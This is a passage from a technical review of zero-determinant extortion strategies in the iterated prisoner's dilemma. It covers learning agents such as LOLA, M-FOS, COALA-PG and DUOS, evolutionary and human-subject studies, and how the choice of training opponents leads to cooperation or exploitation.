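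The learner may still fail to reach full cooperation. On the 2/1/0/−1 scale, consider the class A policy (1, 1/2, 0, 1/8) and a learner that never cooperates after a defection. If the learner answers cooperation with cooperation less than a third of the time, its gradient points towards always defecting, which earns it 0.4 a round. Above a third, the gradient points towards full cooperation, which earns it 1. Some class A policies don't have this problem. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu report that class D policies lead such learners to cooperation from any starting point, which is another reason to prefer a generous ZD strategy.

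They also let the defender adapt. If it adapts much faster than the extortioner, it gives in, as in the case Press and Dyson studied. At intermediate speeds, the two players enter an arms race, and fairness survives only if the defender remains somewhat unbending.

### PSO Gambler

Training can produce an unbending policy without aiming for one, as it did with PSO Gambler. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained PSO Gambler to maximise its total score against a library of more than 170 strategies. They used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate policies through the space of probabilities towards the best ones found so far. The memory-one version is (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.1205).

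In a tournament of 176 strategies, it averaged 2.901 points a round and ranked tenth, although it outscored only about 43 of its 175 opponents head-to-head. Chen and Fu later recognised it as a member of class A. It passes Akin's test, since 0.1205 is well below 1 − 0.5217 = 0.4783.

The next table gives the extortioner's payoff against five fixed policies. The PSO Gambler column uses the formula from *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024).

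| χ | Always cooperate | Win-stay-lose-shift | Generous, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | PSO Gambler | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.56 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.00 |

PSO Gambler penalises extortion more heavily than the generous policy does. Chen and colleagues simulated it on a grid of 100 players alongside full cooperators and extortioners, with successful strategies spreading to neighbouring sites. Even for unlimited χ, they calculated that extortioners would make up 28 per cent of the population in the long run, compared with 39 per cent for PSO Gambler and 33 per cent for full cooperators. Payoffs had only a weak effect on which strategies spread, so the three shares stayed fairly close to a third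 each. Without PSO Gambler, extortioners reached half the population.

PSO Gambler resists extortion but does not reliably avoid exploiting cooperators, a serious weakness that is not visible in its scores. Like every class A policy, it never returns to cooperation after a round in which it defected and the opponent cooperated. If it defects once by accident against a full cooperator, it keeps defecting and earns 5 a round while the cooperator earns 0, until another error ends the pattern.

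Two copies of PSO Gambler also recover slowly from mistakes. They can return to mutual cooperation only if both cooperate after a mutual defection, which has a probability of 0.1205², or about 1.5 per cent. Recovery takes about 100 rounds on average, compared with eight for the generous policy. When errors are rare, the loss of cooperation is proportional to the error rate, which is why Chen and Fu call PSO Gambler robust to noise. But the loss is many times the error rate. With one error per thousand moves, two copies would spend about a sixth of their rounds away from mutual cooperation.

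#### A fixed policy with a longer memory

A policy that remembers two rounds can restore cooperation faster. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to raise both their own payoff and their lead over the opponent. They summarised the result as a policy called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, which copies the opponent's last move except that it forgives a defection in the first round and cooperates after two mutual defections in a row.

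A constant defector would average (5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.33 in a long match under these rules. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating would average 2.5, but no pattern with repeated defections reaches 3. In 20-round matches against 15 other strategies, eight of them ZD, the policy earned more than nearly all the others.

### Why never losing is the wrong target

A designer might instead look for a policy that no opponent can outscore. Wang and Lin (2020), in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, call such policies invincible. They prove that, if T + S > 2P, a memory-one policy is invincible exactly when p₄ = 0, p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1 and p₂ is not 1. An invincible player averages at least 1 point a round, and its opponent averages at most 3.

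Tit-for-tat meets these conditions for invincibility, but so do always defecting and every extortion strategy. Wang and Lin showed that an invincible policy that always cooperates after mutual cooperation is also good in Akin's sense. But because p₄ = 0, two invincible players can never leave mutual defection once they reach it. The generous policy and PSO Gambler can both leave it, which is why an opponent can outscore them.

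### The price of resistance

Resisting extortion lowers the defender's payoff whenever the opponent doesn't respond to the resistance. The table compares the main candidate policies, with the defender's payoff first in each pair.

| Defender's policy | Against the χ = 3 extortioner | Against a constant defector | Guarantee against every opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 / 3.73 | 0 / 5 | None beyond the payoffs of the game |
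| Always defect | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | Opponent gets at most 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | Both get the same |
| Generous, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 1.40 / 2.20 | 0.78 / 1.89 | Defender's shortfall from 3 is twice the opponent's |
| PSO Gambler | 1.30 / 1.91 | 0.80 / 1.81 | Opponent gets 3 only if both do |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1.45 / 2.36 | 0.50 / 3.00 | Opponent gets at most 3 |

Against an extortioner that never changes, the generous defender earns 0.51 points less per round than it would by cooperating fully, and the extortioner earns 1.53 less. A defender that refuses with tit-for-tat loses more, 0.91 per round. The generous policy does worse against a constant defector, earning 0.78 instead of 1, but no opponent can push its score below 0.78.

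A fixed policy also earns less than it could against some opponents. Suppose an opponent cooperates at random half the time, whatever the defender does. Always defecting would earn the defender 3 a round, while the generous policy earns about 2.12. An adaptive agent could learn to defect against this opponent, but that ability to adapt would also let an extortioner teach it to give in.

### What the defence assumes

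The defender must know the payoffs, because the policy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) passes Akin's test only if (T − R)/(R − S) is below 7/8. With the other payoffs unchanged, the test fails once the temptation payoff exceeds 5.625. With a temptation payoff of 5.8, an opponent that defected after every mutual cooperation and cooperated otherwise would average 3.06. Full cooperation would earn it only 3, so cooperating fully would no longer be its best reply.

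Observation errors must also be rare. Akin's guarantee applies to long-run averages in a game where both players see every move correctly, and mistaken observations weaken the payoff relation that a ZD defender enforces. A slightly imperfect extortioner is less of a problem, since Chen and Fu found that their classes A and D change little if the extortioner sometimes cooperates after mutual defection.

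Most importantly, the opponent must be optimising its own payoff and able to change its policy. An opponent that optimises only for finishing ahead gains nothing by stopping, since 2.20 against 1.40 still puts it ahead. The defence works against extortioners that learn during play and those whose developers update them in response to poor results.

The defender's commitment must last long enough for the opponent to respond. Chen and Fu warn that players may fail to recognise extortion or may give up resisting too soon. An agent that uses the generous policy with everyone does not need to recognise extortion, and freezing the policy keeps it from giving up. People often resist extortion without any such commitment. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners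 even when this reduced their own payoffs.

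## Whether refusing extortion pays: evolving populations and human players

Refusing a fixed extortioner always lowers the defender's own payoff. Refusal can still be worthwhile if it makes extortion so unprofitable that extortioners become rarer or offer better terms. Researchers have studied this in simulated populations, where successful strategies spread, and in laboratory experiments, where people play against extortionate programs.

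### What extortioners earn from one another

In evolutionary game theory, each player in a population uses a strategy against many others, and strategies with higher average payoffs spread. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives cannot spread once everyone uses it. A strategy's success therefore depends heavily on what it earns against copies of itself, and two extortioners earn only 1 point each per round.

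Suppose extortioners with χ = 3 enter a population of full cooperators. The first ones average 3.73, while the cooperators earn 3 from one another. As extortioners multiply, they meet each other more often, and they lose their advantage once they make up four ninths of the population, where both types average 2.52. A constant defector would average 3.22 in that population, so defection would spread next.

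Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, showed that no extortion strategy with a finite χ above 1 is evolutionarily stable. Their simulations used an equalizer, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent to 2 points a round. It beats win-stay-lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but two win-stay-lose-shift players earn 3 each. Since both strategies earn 2 against an equalizer, win-stay-lose-shift has the higher average score in any mixed population. It eliminated the equalizer from any starting mix in the standard equations for large populations, and simulations with 1,024 agents followed the same course.

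The equalizer does better against some forgiving strategies. It averages 2.125 against one that Adami and Hintze had evolved in earlier work, slightly more than the 2.11 that strategy averages against itself. But when they let strategies mutate, populations that began with the equalizer evolved into the forgiving strategy over about 500 generations. Most mutations of a ZD strategy make it no longer ZD, so it loses its control over the opponent's payoff.

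These results depend on the extortioner treating all opponents alike. Adami and Hintze found that ZD players who recognise and cooperate with their own kind can be stable, although they expected opponents to evolve ways of defeating the recognition. This exception matters for trained agents such as DUOS, which cooperated with its copies in nearly every round but still exploited naive learners, so poor results against copies would not have put it at a disadvantage.

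### Extortion as a route out of defection

In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of players who occasionally copied one another, favoring strategies that earned more. When only constant defectors and win-stay-lose-shift players were available, the population could stay trapped in defection for a long time. Adding extortioners helped it escape. In a population of defectors, an extortioner earns the same as a constant defector, so extortioners can spread by chance, and win-stay-lose-shift players can then replace them.

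The last step requires a population size M larger than 1 + χ. A single win-stay-lose-shift player among extortioners gains g over the mutual-defection payoff in every match. An extortioner gains χg in its one match with that player and nothing in its M − 2 matches with other extortioners, for an average of χg/(M − 1). The win-stay-lose-shift player therefore earns more than the extortioners when M − 1 exceeds χ. With χ = 3, five players are enough.

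Hilbe and colleagues then allowed any memory-one strategy to appear by mutation. Populations of more than about ten players spent less time near extortion strategies than chance would predict. Smaller populations favoured extortion because lowering rivals' payoffs gives a player a large relative advantage when it has few of them.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that the strategies in large populations change in a cycle. Extortioners appear temporarily and help the population move from selfish strategies to compliant ones, which never earn more than their opponents. Other strategies can later undermine the compliant ones.

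Whether extortion survives also depends on how players change strategy. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, placed players on networks where they interacted only with their neighbours. Extortion always died out if players imitated successful neighbours. Under myopic updating, in which a player adopts whatever would raise its own payoff against its neighbours' current strategies, extortion could survive alongside four other strategies if the temptation payoff was large enough or some players had many more neighbours than others. Naive learners are closer to myopic updaters than to imitators, so the failure of extortion under imitation may not carry over to them.

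### When two populations adapt at different speeds

Extortioners avoid the low payoffs of playing one another if they and their victims belong to separate populations. Hilbe and colleagues modelled this case with hosts and symbionts, which live on or inside the hosts. Each host played the repeated game with its own group of symbionts, and members of both species reproduced in proportion to their payoffs.

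When the two species evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first because they adjusted quickly to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect.

The slower side wins because it keeps its strategy long enough for the other side to adapt to it. An extortioner that adapted quickly would have an incentive to defect outright as soon as its victims cooperated, and the victims would then have no reason to cooperate. A deployed agent that updates after every match is in the symbionts' position when it faces a policy that a developer revises once a year.

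### How generous strategies take over

Stewart and Plotkin tested whether any ZD strategies do well in a single population. They simulated populations of 100 players in a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. Each population started with an extortion strategy, which mutations could then change. Averaged over 1,000 populations, the strategies moved steadily from extortion to generosity.

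They also worked out how generous a ZD strategy can be before others displace it. They call a strategy robust if no mutant is more likely to replace it than a mutation with no effect on payoffs would be. In a population of N players under weak selection, a generous ZD strategy is robust if its shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is larger than the opponent's, but no more than (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times as large.

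This limit is 1.97 for 100 players and never reaches 2, so the policy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), whose multiple is exactly 2, narrowly fails the test in every finite population. The version with a multiple of 1.5 passes with five or more players. This is a reason to choose the 1.5 version for an agent that will compete with many others, even though it recovers more slowly from mistakes.

When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent over 100 times as long near robust generous strategies as expected by chance, except when they were very small. Win-stay-lose-shift also did well but was not robust, and they found a strategy that could replace it.

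### Selection among learning rules

In these models, evolution acts on strategies. A developer of learning agents also has to choose each agent's learning objective, and the obvious choice is the agent's own payoff. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) tested that objective against an alternative in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

Their selfish learner repeatedly tries a small random change to its memory-one policy and keeps it if its own payoff rises. The alternative, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), judges each change by one of two other standards. It keeps a change either because the two players' total payoff rises or because the gap between their payoffs shrinks. It uses the total with probability

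ω = exp(−(gap)²/2σ²),

and the gap otherwise. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the prisoner's dilemma, ω is 1 when payoffs are equal, 0.61 when they differ by 0.1 and only 0.01 when they differ by 0.3. The learner therefore looks for joint gains until its partner pulls ahead, and then mostly tries to close the gap.

McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of learners with random starting policies on the 2/1/0/−1 payoff scale. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of runs, but when one of the two used FMTL, most runs ended in mutual cooperation. FMTL needed to consider both the total payoff and the gap between the players' payoffs. A learner that maximized only the total ended up cooperating with a defector, while one that minimized only the gap settled for equal but low payoffs.

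They then let the learning rules compete, using the payoffs each pair reached after a given number of learning steps. Selfish learning won when players had fewer than about 20 steps. Beyond about 60 steps, FMTL took over even when it started at 0.1 per cent of the population. A selfish learner never earned less than its FMTL partner, but selfish learners did so badly against each other that they died out.

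FMTL requires the partner's payoff as an input, which a real agent may not be able to observe. It also did not always win against selfish learning, which could persist in some games where selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff but divide it unfairly.

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) keeps the selfish objective and lets evolution set how strictly a learner follows it. Learners play a one-shot game many times. From time to time, a learner considers its other move and switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the payoff it would gain and β is its sensitivity to that gain. At β = 0 it switches with probability 1/2 regardless of payoff, and at very high β it switches only when that would raise its payoff.

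In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, sensitivity rose without limit. The exceptions were games in which defecting against a cooperator gained very little. In any pair, the more sensitive learner defected more and earned more, so selection favoured it. But average payoffs fell as the whole population became more sensitive.

In Chicken, sensitivity settled at a moderate level, 5.58 in the main example. In that example, a player who swerves alone gets 0.1, one who drives straight alone gets 1.5, and both get 0 if they crash. A learner with a sensitivity of β = 2 that is earning 0.1 by swerving alone has a 45 per cent chance of driving straight when it reconsiders, because a crash would lower its payoff by only 0.1. A highly sensitive opponent then swerves to gain 0.1, and the noisy learner collects 1.5. The noisy learner is now less likely to switch, because swerving would lower its payoff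 by 0.5. Couto and colleagues compare the result to the Red King effect, because the player that responds less to payoffs earns more.

These two studies appear to conflict over the prisoner's dilemma because they give learners different options. Couto and colleagues mostly studied players who choose a single move, which leaves them no way to reward cooperation. When players could choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting in a repeated game, the outcome depended on how much they valued future rounds. For a builder, the main lesson is to compare learning rules after long training and to include copies of the learner among its opponents. A short test favours the purely selfish learner, which is also the easiest for an extortioner to lead into giving in.

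### People against extortionate programs

Two groups of experimenters paired people with ZD programs and reached opposite conclusions about whether extortionate or generous programs earn more. Both groups used an extortion strategy with χ = 3 and a generous strategy whose shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is three times the opponent's. Cooperating more raised a subject's payoff at the same rate against either program.

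| | Hilbe and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 60 biology students in Germany | 256 students at a laboratory in China |
| Rounds | 60 | 60 or 500 |
| Knew the opponent was a program | No | Half of them |
| Payoffs | €0.50/0.30/0.10/0 a round | 5/3/1/0 points, later exchanged for cash |

In the German experiment, Hilbe and colleagues also tested milder versions of both programs. Subjects cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with extortioners and 68 per cent with generous programs. The strong extortioner beat its opponents but earned €0.192 a round, less than the €0.237 earned by the strong generous program. In the last ten rounds, a third of the subjects facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

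Refusal worked as a costly punishment. A subject who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about €0.011 a round and cost the strong extortioner €0.029. Over half of the subjects said afterwards that concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) suspected that 60 rounds were too few for subjects to work out a probabilistic strategy. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, they had 64 subjects play 500 rounds and told them their opponent was a fixed computer program. The extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, the payoff for steady mutual cooperation.

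This design changed both the length and the information, so it could not show which mattered. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) added the missing combinations, with 32 subjects playing against each program under each condition.

| Rounds | Subjects knew it was a program | Program that earned more | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
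|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 | No | Generous, by a wider margin | Fell |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100 |

A longer game helped the extortioner only when subjects knew they faced a program, so length alone does not explain the difference. Subjects who didn't know became less cooperative with the extortioner over 500 rounds, although they had more than eight times as many rounds as the German subjects to discover that cooperating raised their payoff.

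Money doesn't explain it either. In the 500-round experiment, subjects took home about 50 yuan, including 5 for turning up. That is roughly 0.04 yuan a point, or about half a euro cent at the time. The German subjects earned 10 cents a point, so refusing cost them far more per round, but they still refused. In China, the points and the programs' policies were also the same for informed and uninformed subjects.

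The information changed how subjects responded to defection. The German subjects cooperated in 81 per cent of rounds after the program cooperated and in 22 per cent after it defected. Xu and colleagues found a much smaller gap with the extortioner, with 78 per cent cooperation after it cooperated and 61 per cent after it defected. People who know their opponent is a machine may feel less need to punish it.

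Another possible reason is that the instructions described a *fixed* computer program, and refusing a program that cannot change has no strategic value. The experiment can't separate a weaker sense of unfairness from the belief that resistance is pointless, and Wang and colleagues left open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way.

McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the German data and found that cooperation with both strong programs began at 31 per cent. By the last three rounds it had reached 85 per cent with the generous program but only 33 per cent with the extortioner. Selfish learning cannot produce this pattern. In simulations, selfish learners came to cooperate equally with both programs, whereas FMTL learners cooperated fully only with the generous one.

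People also try to extort one another. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that players succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

### When refusal is worth its cost

Refusing an extortioner that never changes only loses points, but the loss is small overall if such opponents are rare. If extortioners with χ = 3 account for one match in a hundred, the generous policy with a multiple of 2 loses about 0.005 points a round on average, which is little to give up for protection against opponents that adapt.

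Refusing extortion is worthwhile if the extortioner, or whoever maintains it, responds to poor results. A developer whose agent meets only full cooperators can earn 3.73 with extortion and 3 with fair play. If more than about 48 per cent of the opponents use the generous policy, extortion averages less than 3. If the resisters use tit-for-tat instead, 27 per cent is enough. A company whose agents make up a large share of a market could reach these percentages by itself.

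Everyone benefits when some players refuse extortion, including those who would give in to it. A full cooperator earns as much as a generous player when there are no extortioners, and more whenever one appears. Users may therefore switch to more compliant agents once extortion has become rare, which would make extortion profitable again.

Longer interactions favour refusal only if the extortioner can change its terms partway through, because fair play in later rounds can then make up for the payoff lost by refusing. Against a program with a fixed strategy, extra rounds only give a learner more time to discover that giving in earns a higher payoff, as they did for the informed subjects in China. An agent that keeps learning during play needs a reason to refuse besides its own immediate payoff, such as FMTL's aversion to unequal payoffs.

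## Choosing the training population

A developer who wants cooperation can change a learner's objective, as FMTL does, or keep the selfish objective and change the opponents. The choice of training opponents can determine how well learning-aware agents do together. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS, the method that treats an opponent's whole lifetime as one problem, on two populations. Agents that had met only naive learners earned less with each other in the prisoner's dilemma than pairs of naive learners did. Agents whose training shifted gradually from naive learners to self-play averaged 2.99 points a round with each other, where full cooperation gives 3.

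### From naive learners to self-play

The gradual shift comes from Lu and colleagues, who needed it because M-FOS treats the opponent's learning as part of the environment. If two M-FOS agents train together from the start, each is an ordinary independent learner in a larger game, and the result depends heavily on their starting policies. The researchers based the shift on the tracing procedure from game theory, in which players start from a shared expectation of how an opponent behaves and then repeatedly adjust to each other. In M-FOS, the starting expectation is that the opponent is a naive learner.

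The schedule has one parameter, λ, the probability that an M-FOS agent meets a naive learner instead of another M-FOS agent. It starts at 1 and falls to 0, slowly enough for the agents to stay close to their best play against the current mix. Lee and colleagues found the rate in the released code. In the prisoner's dilemma, λ falls by 0.0015 per update, reaching one half after about 333 of the 1,024 updates and zero at update 667. In their own runs, the last update against naive learners came between updates 619 and 650, so almost 40 per cent of the training was pure self-play.

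Two M-FOS agents trained on this schedule averaged −1.01 each on the 0/−1/−2/−3 scale, where steady cooperation gives −1. Their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. Cooperation lasted through hundreds of updates without naive learners, which suggests that naive learners are needed to start it but not to sustain it.

A different agent held a naive learner below the mutual-defection payoff, so this cooperative agent's self-play score doesn't show how it would treat a naive learner.

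The schedule is also less reliable in a more complex game. Lee and colleagues ran the original code for Coin Game three times. They required at least two runs to reach a self-play score of 15.4, three quarters of the published figure. The scores were 8.7, 14.4 and 22.4, so only one run passed.

### How two extortioners come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues offer an explanation for the schedule's success. A learning-aware agent that plays a naive learner can observe it changing from match to match, and gets the most reward by extorting it. When two learning-aware agents play each other, neither can observe the other learning, because both update only at the end of a lifetime. Each can only adjust to the other's current policy, as a naive learner would. If that policy is extortionate, an agent gets more reward by cooperating more.

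To test this, the researchers first trained agents against naive learners until the agents became extortioners, then trained these extortioners against each other. Their policies became cooperative. The same happened when an agent trained against copies of itself.

This is consistent with the earlier result that two extortioners end up in mutual defection, because that result assumes that neither changes its policy. Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for when cooperating more raises an agent's payoff shows why both would change. On the 2/1/0/−1 scale, the fastest-reacting extortioner with factor χ cooperates with probability (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1) after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. Its reciprocity is therefore always above one half, the level above which the opponent gains by cooperating more. With χ = 3, the probability is 5/7, so an extra act of cooperation loses the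 opponent 1 point and brings back 2 × 5/7 = 1.43. Each of two deadlocked extortioners would therefore gain by cooperating after some of the other's defections.

Forgiving defections lowers an extortioner's reciprocity, though, and if both players' reciprocity falls to one half too soon, neither has a reason to cooperate more. When two extortioners take small, equal gradient steps and respond only to each other's last move, they reach full cooperation if both have χ = 3, but if both have χ = 5 they stall with each cooperating in about 38 per cent of rounds.

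The successful pair settles on a policy that always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives half of all defections. Wolfe and Plotkin's populations with varied step sizes settled on the same policy. It is an equalizer, which means every opponent earns 1 point a round against it, whether that opponent always cooperates or always defects. Against a constant defector, the forgiving player gets −0.5. Agents can thus learn to cooperate with each other without learning to resist exploitation.

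### What naive learners contribute

Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents against a mixed pool of naive learners and other learning-aware agents. The agents reached cooperation, because playing naive learners moves them from defection towards extortion, and playing one another then moves them from extortion towards cooperation. Agents trained only against other learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because none could observe how its play changed what another agent learned.

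Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed pool, since an agent can always gain by leading a naive learner away from defection. Agents that started out cooperating only 1 per cent of the time soon learned to do this. They took longer to cooperate with each other because shaping a naive learner does not require opening with cooperation. Once the agents reciprocated, they had a reason to open with cooperation against one another, and they switched to full cooperation fairly abruptly.

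Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in this pool either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved to policies that led naive learners to cooperate faster, although these agents still cooperated fully with each other.

These experiments used memory-one policies and exact payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues then repeated the test with recurrent agents that learned from sampled play. Each of the four learning-aware agents in the pool met a naive learner in three quarters of its lifetimes and another learning-aware agent in the rest. Agents received no label identifying the type of opponent. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another, but cooperation failed when the researchers removed the naive learners.

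The update rule also mattered. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule in the same pool ended up defecting because that rule gives too much weight to immediate payoffs. Training an M-FOS agent with a COALA-PG agent as its learning-aware partner largely made up for this flaw, and both agents averaged about 0.85 points a round, where full cooperation gives 1.

The mixed pool also worked in CleanUp-lite, the game with an orchard and a polluted river. COALA-PG agents zapped each other less and divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with other methods. Naive learners needed too many matches to learn this game from scratch, so each one started as a copy of a current learning-aware agent.

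Variety in learning speed can help even without learning-aware agents. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population with identical step sizes cannot recover cooperation after a disturbance, whereas one with varied step sizes can. A developer can easily add this variety by giving the naive learners in the pool different step sizes.

### LOLA as a mixed pool in one rule

The same two pressures explain why LOLA cooperates when it predicts few of its opponent's updates and extorts when it predicts many. After one or two predicted updates, the predicted opponent is still close enough to the real one to serve as both the naive learner and the equal in a mixed pool, but after 20 it serves only as the naive learner.

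To check this, Meulemans and colleagues restored the missing pressure by mixing LOLA's gradient with the ordinary gradient against the opponent's actual policy, which serves the same purpose as including an equal in the training pool. The ordinary gradient got 25 per cent of the weight when LOLA predicted three updates, 40 per cent when it predicted ten and 60 per cent when it predicted 20. Pairs that predicted many updates earned more with this correction.

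### Agents that adapt within a match

In Weis and colleagues' experiments, the agents themselves take the place of the naive learners. Each agent is a recurrent network that reads the whole history of a 100-round match. It plays half of its matches against another such agent and half against a memory-one policy whose five probabilities are drawn at random. It must infer from the play which kind of opponent it faces.

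The researchers trained agents with two methods, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and predictive policy improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard policy-gradient method in which the network also estimates its future payoff. PPI trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, a PPI agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds and becomes more likely to choose the move that leads to higher payoffs. The network then trains again on the resulting games. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other.

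To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps.

1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one policies. It learned to identify its opponent and move to a best response within the match, without any change to its weights.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, since an agent that adapts within a match can be led towards cooperation just as a naive learner can between matches.
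3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative during the match, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

The second step worked better for A2C than for PPI. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 points a round and the PPI extortioner about 0.9, less than the 1 point fair cooperation would have given it. A fixed extortion strategy with χ = 2.5 would also earn 1.25 against a full cooperator. But the A2C agent played irregularly, and Weis and colleagues thought its play looked more like an attack tailored to this victim. The PPI agent's play was closer to ordinary extortion.

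In the third step, the PPI agents reached cooperation. The A2C agents moved towards it at first, but some of the five runs later fell back into defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

The full mixed pool combines these steps. Early in training, before the agents settled on cooperation, they started matches by trying to extort each other, and both became more cooperative as the match went on.

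Two changes to the pool each led to mutual defection. In one, the researchers told each agent either its fixed opponent's probabilities or that its opponent was another learning agent. The agent then didn't need to work out its opponent's policy during the match, so there was no adaptation for the opponent to influence. In the other, they removed the random policies, so the agents had no reason to learn to adapt. For PPI, they also replaced the initial training data with games of random moves, so this test removed variety from both the pool and the initial data.

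Agents don't always need hidden identities to learn to cooperate, since M-FOS agents see their opponent's policy directly and still cooperate in self-play. Hiding identity matters in Weis and colleagues' pool because an extortioner there can exploit only its opponent's adaptation within a match.

### Cooperation that depends on weakness

Under this explanation, agents learn to cooperate because each can be extorted. Partners would have nothing to gain by shaping an agent that never gave in, so the pressure that turns extortion into cooperation would disappear. A developer who makes an agent impossible to extort early in training may therefore prevent cooperation from developing.

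A developer may be able to remove this vulnerability later in training. M-FOS's agents first learned to exploit naive learners, and by the end of the training schedule they played close to tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate fully, and neither can be extorted at a profit.

Weis and colleagues' pool makes that harder because half of the matches still reward adapting to whatever the opponent does. They tested extortion against an agent trained only against fixed policies, so the test doesn't show how easily a new opponent could extort agents trained in the full pool. To measure that, a developer would have to freeze one of those agents and repeat the second step against it.

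### Equals and weaker opponents

Agents that learn to cooperate in a mixed pool may still extort some opponents. Meulemans and colleagues' recurrent agents cooperated with other learning-aware agents but continued to extort naive learners. Hiding the opponent's identity did not prevent this, because the agents could infer it from how the opponent played. The extortion follows from the objective, since a selfish agent that meets naive learners in three quarters of its lifetimes gets more reward by exploiting them.

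Weis and colleagues' agents had a similar incentive. During training, they defected heavily once they identified a fixed opponent that did not play like tit-for-tat. The best response to a policy that always cooperates is to defect in every round, which gives the cooperator a payoff of −1. Training against half of the pool therefore rewards agents for exploiting opponents that do not retaliate.

DUOS learned the same two-sided behaviour from a different mix of opponents. In its first stage of training, it played copies of itself 40 per cent of the time, naive learners 40 per cent, near-constant cooperators 10 per cent and near-constant defectors 10 per cent.

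An agent's memory affects whether it can treat opponents differently. The memory-one agents in Meulemans and colleagues' first experiments had to use the same policy against every opponent. If two copies of such a policy cooperate fully from the first round, the policy must cooperate at the start and after mutual cooperation, so a naive learner that has learned to cooperate fully gets the same 1 point a round as its partner. A recurrent agent, however, can keep cooperating with equals and betray a naive learner near the end of a lifetime. A developer who wants a restrained agent could clear its memory between matches or limit what it can remember, though this would make the agent somewhat less adaptable.

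Whether opponents are equals also depends on how often each one learns. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to train COALA-PG against LOLA because the contest would have been unfair. LOLA updates between matches, so a COALA-PG agent would repeatedly observe LOLA's whole learning process, while LOLA would never observe COALA-PG updating. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA just as it extorts naive learners, even though LOLA is also learning-aware.

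### A failed reproduction

The evidence for mixed pools is weaker than the evidence for extortion. COALA-PG has no released code, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper and set pass marks before running their checks. Training against naive learners alone passed, with returns of 1.38 and 1.40 against a pass mark of 0.40. Training in the mixed pool failed, scoring 0.035 against a pass mark of 0.5, and failed again when they used the number of optimiser steps given in the paper.

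The reconstruction reproduced extortion more easily than cooperation. This does not refute the original result, because the reconstruction may lack a detail that the original needed. But a developer who follows the published recipe and gets some detail wrong could end up with an agent that extorts naive learners and cannot cooperate.

Weis and colleagues' results support the explanation but don't independently confirm it, because the two teams share several members and work in the same group at Google. Lee and colleagues provide better independent support. They successfully reran M-FOS's schedule in the prisoner's dilemma, which confirmed that agents can move from playing against naive learners to cooperative self-play, although the schedule tests a gradual shift rather than a constant mix.

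Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS only against itself, without naive learners, and its copies reached full cooperation within ten matches. However, the training credited both copies with their average payoff, so neither could gain at the other's expense. This makes cooperation much easier to learn, so the result is only weak evidence that naive learners are unnecessary when each agent maximises its own payoff.

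### The builder's choices

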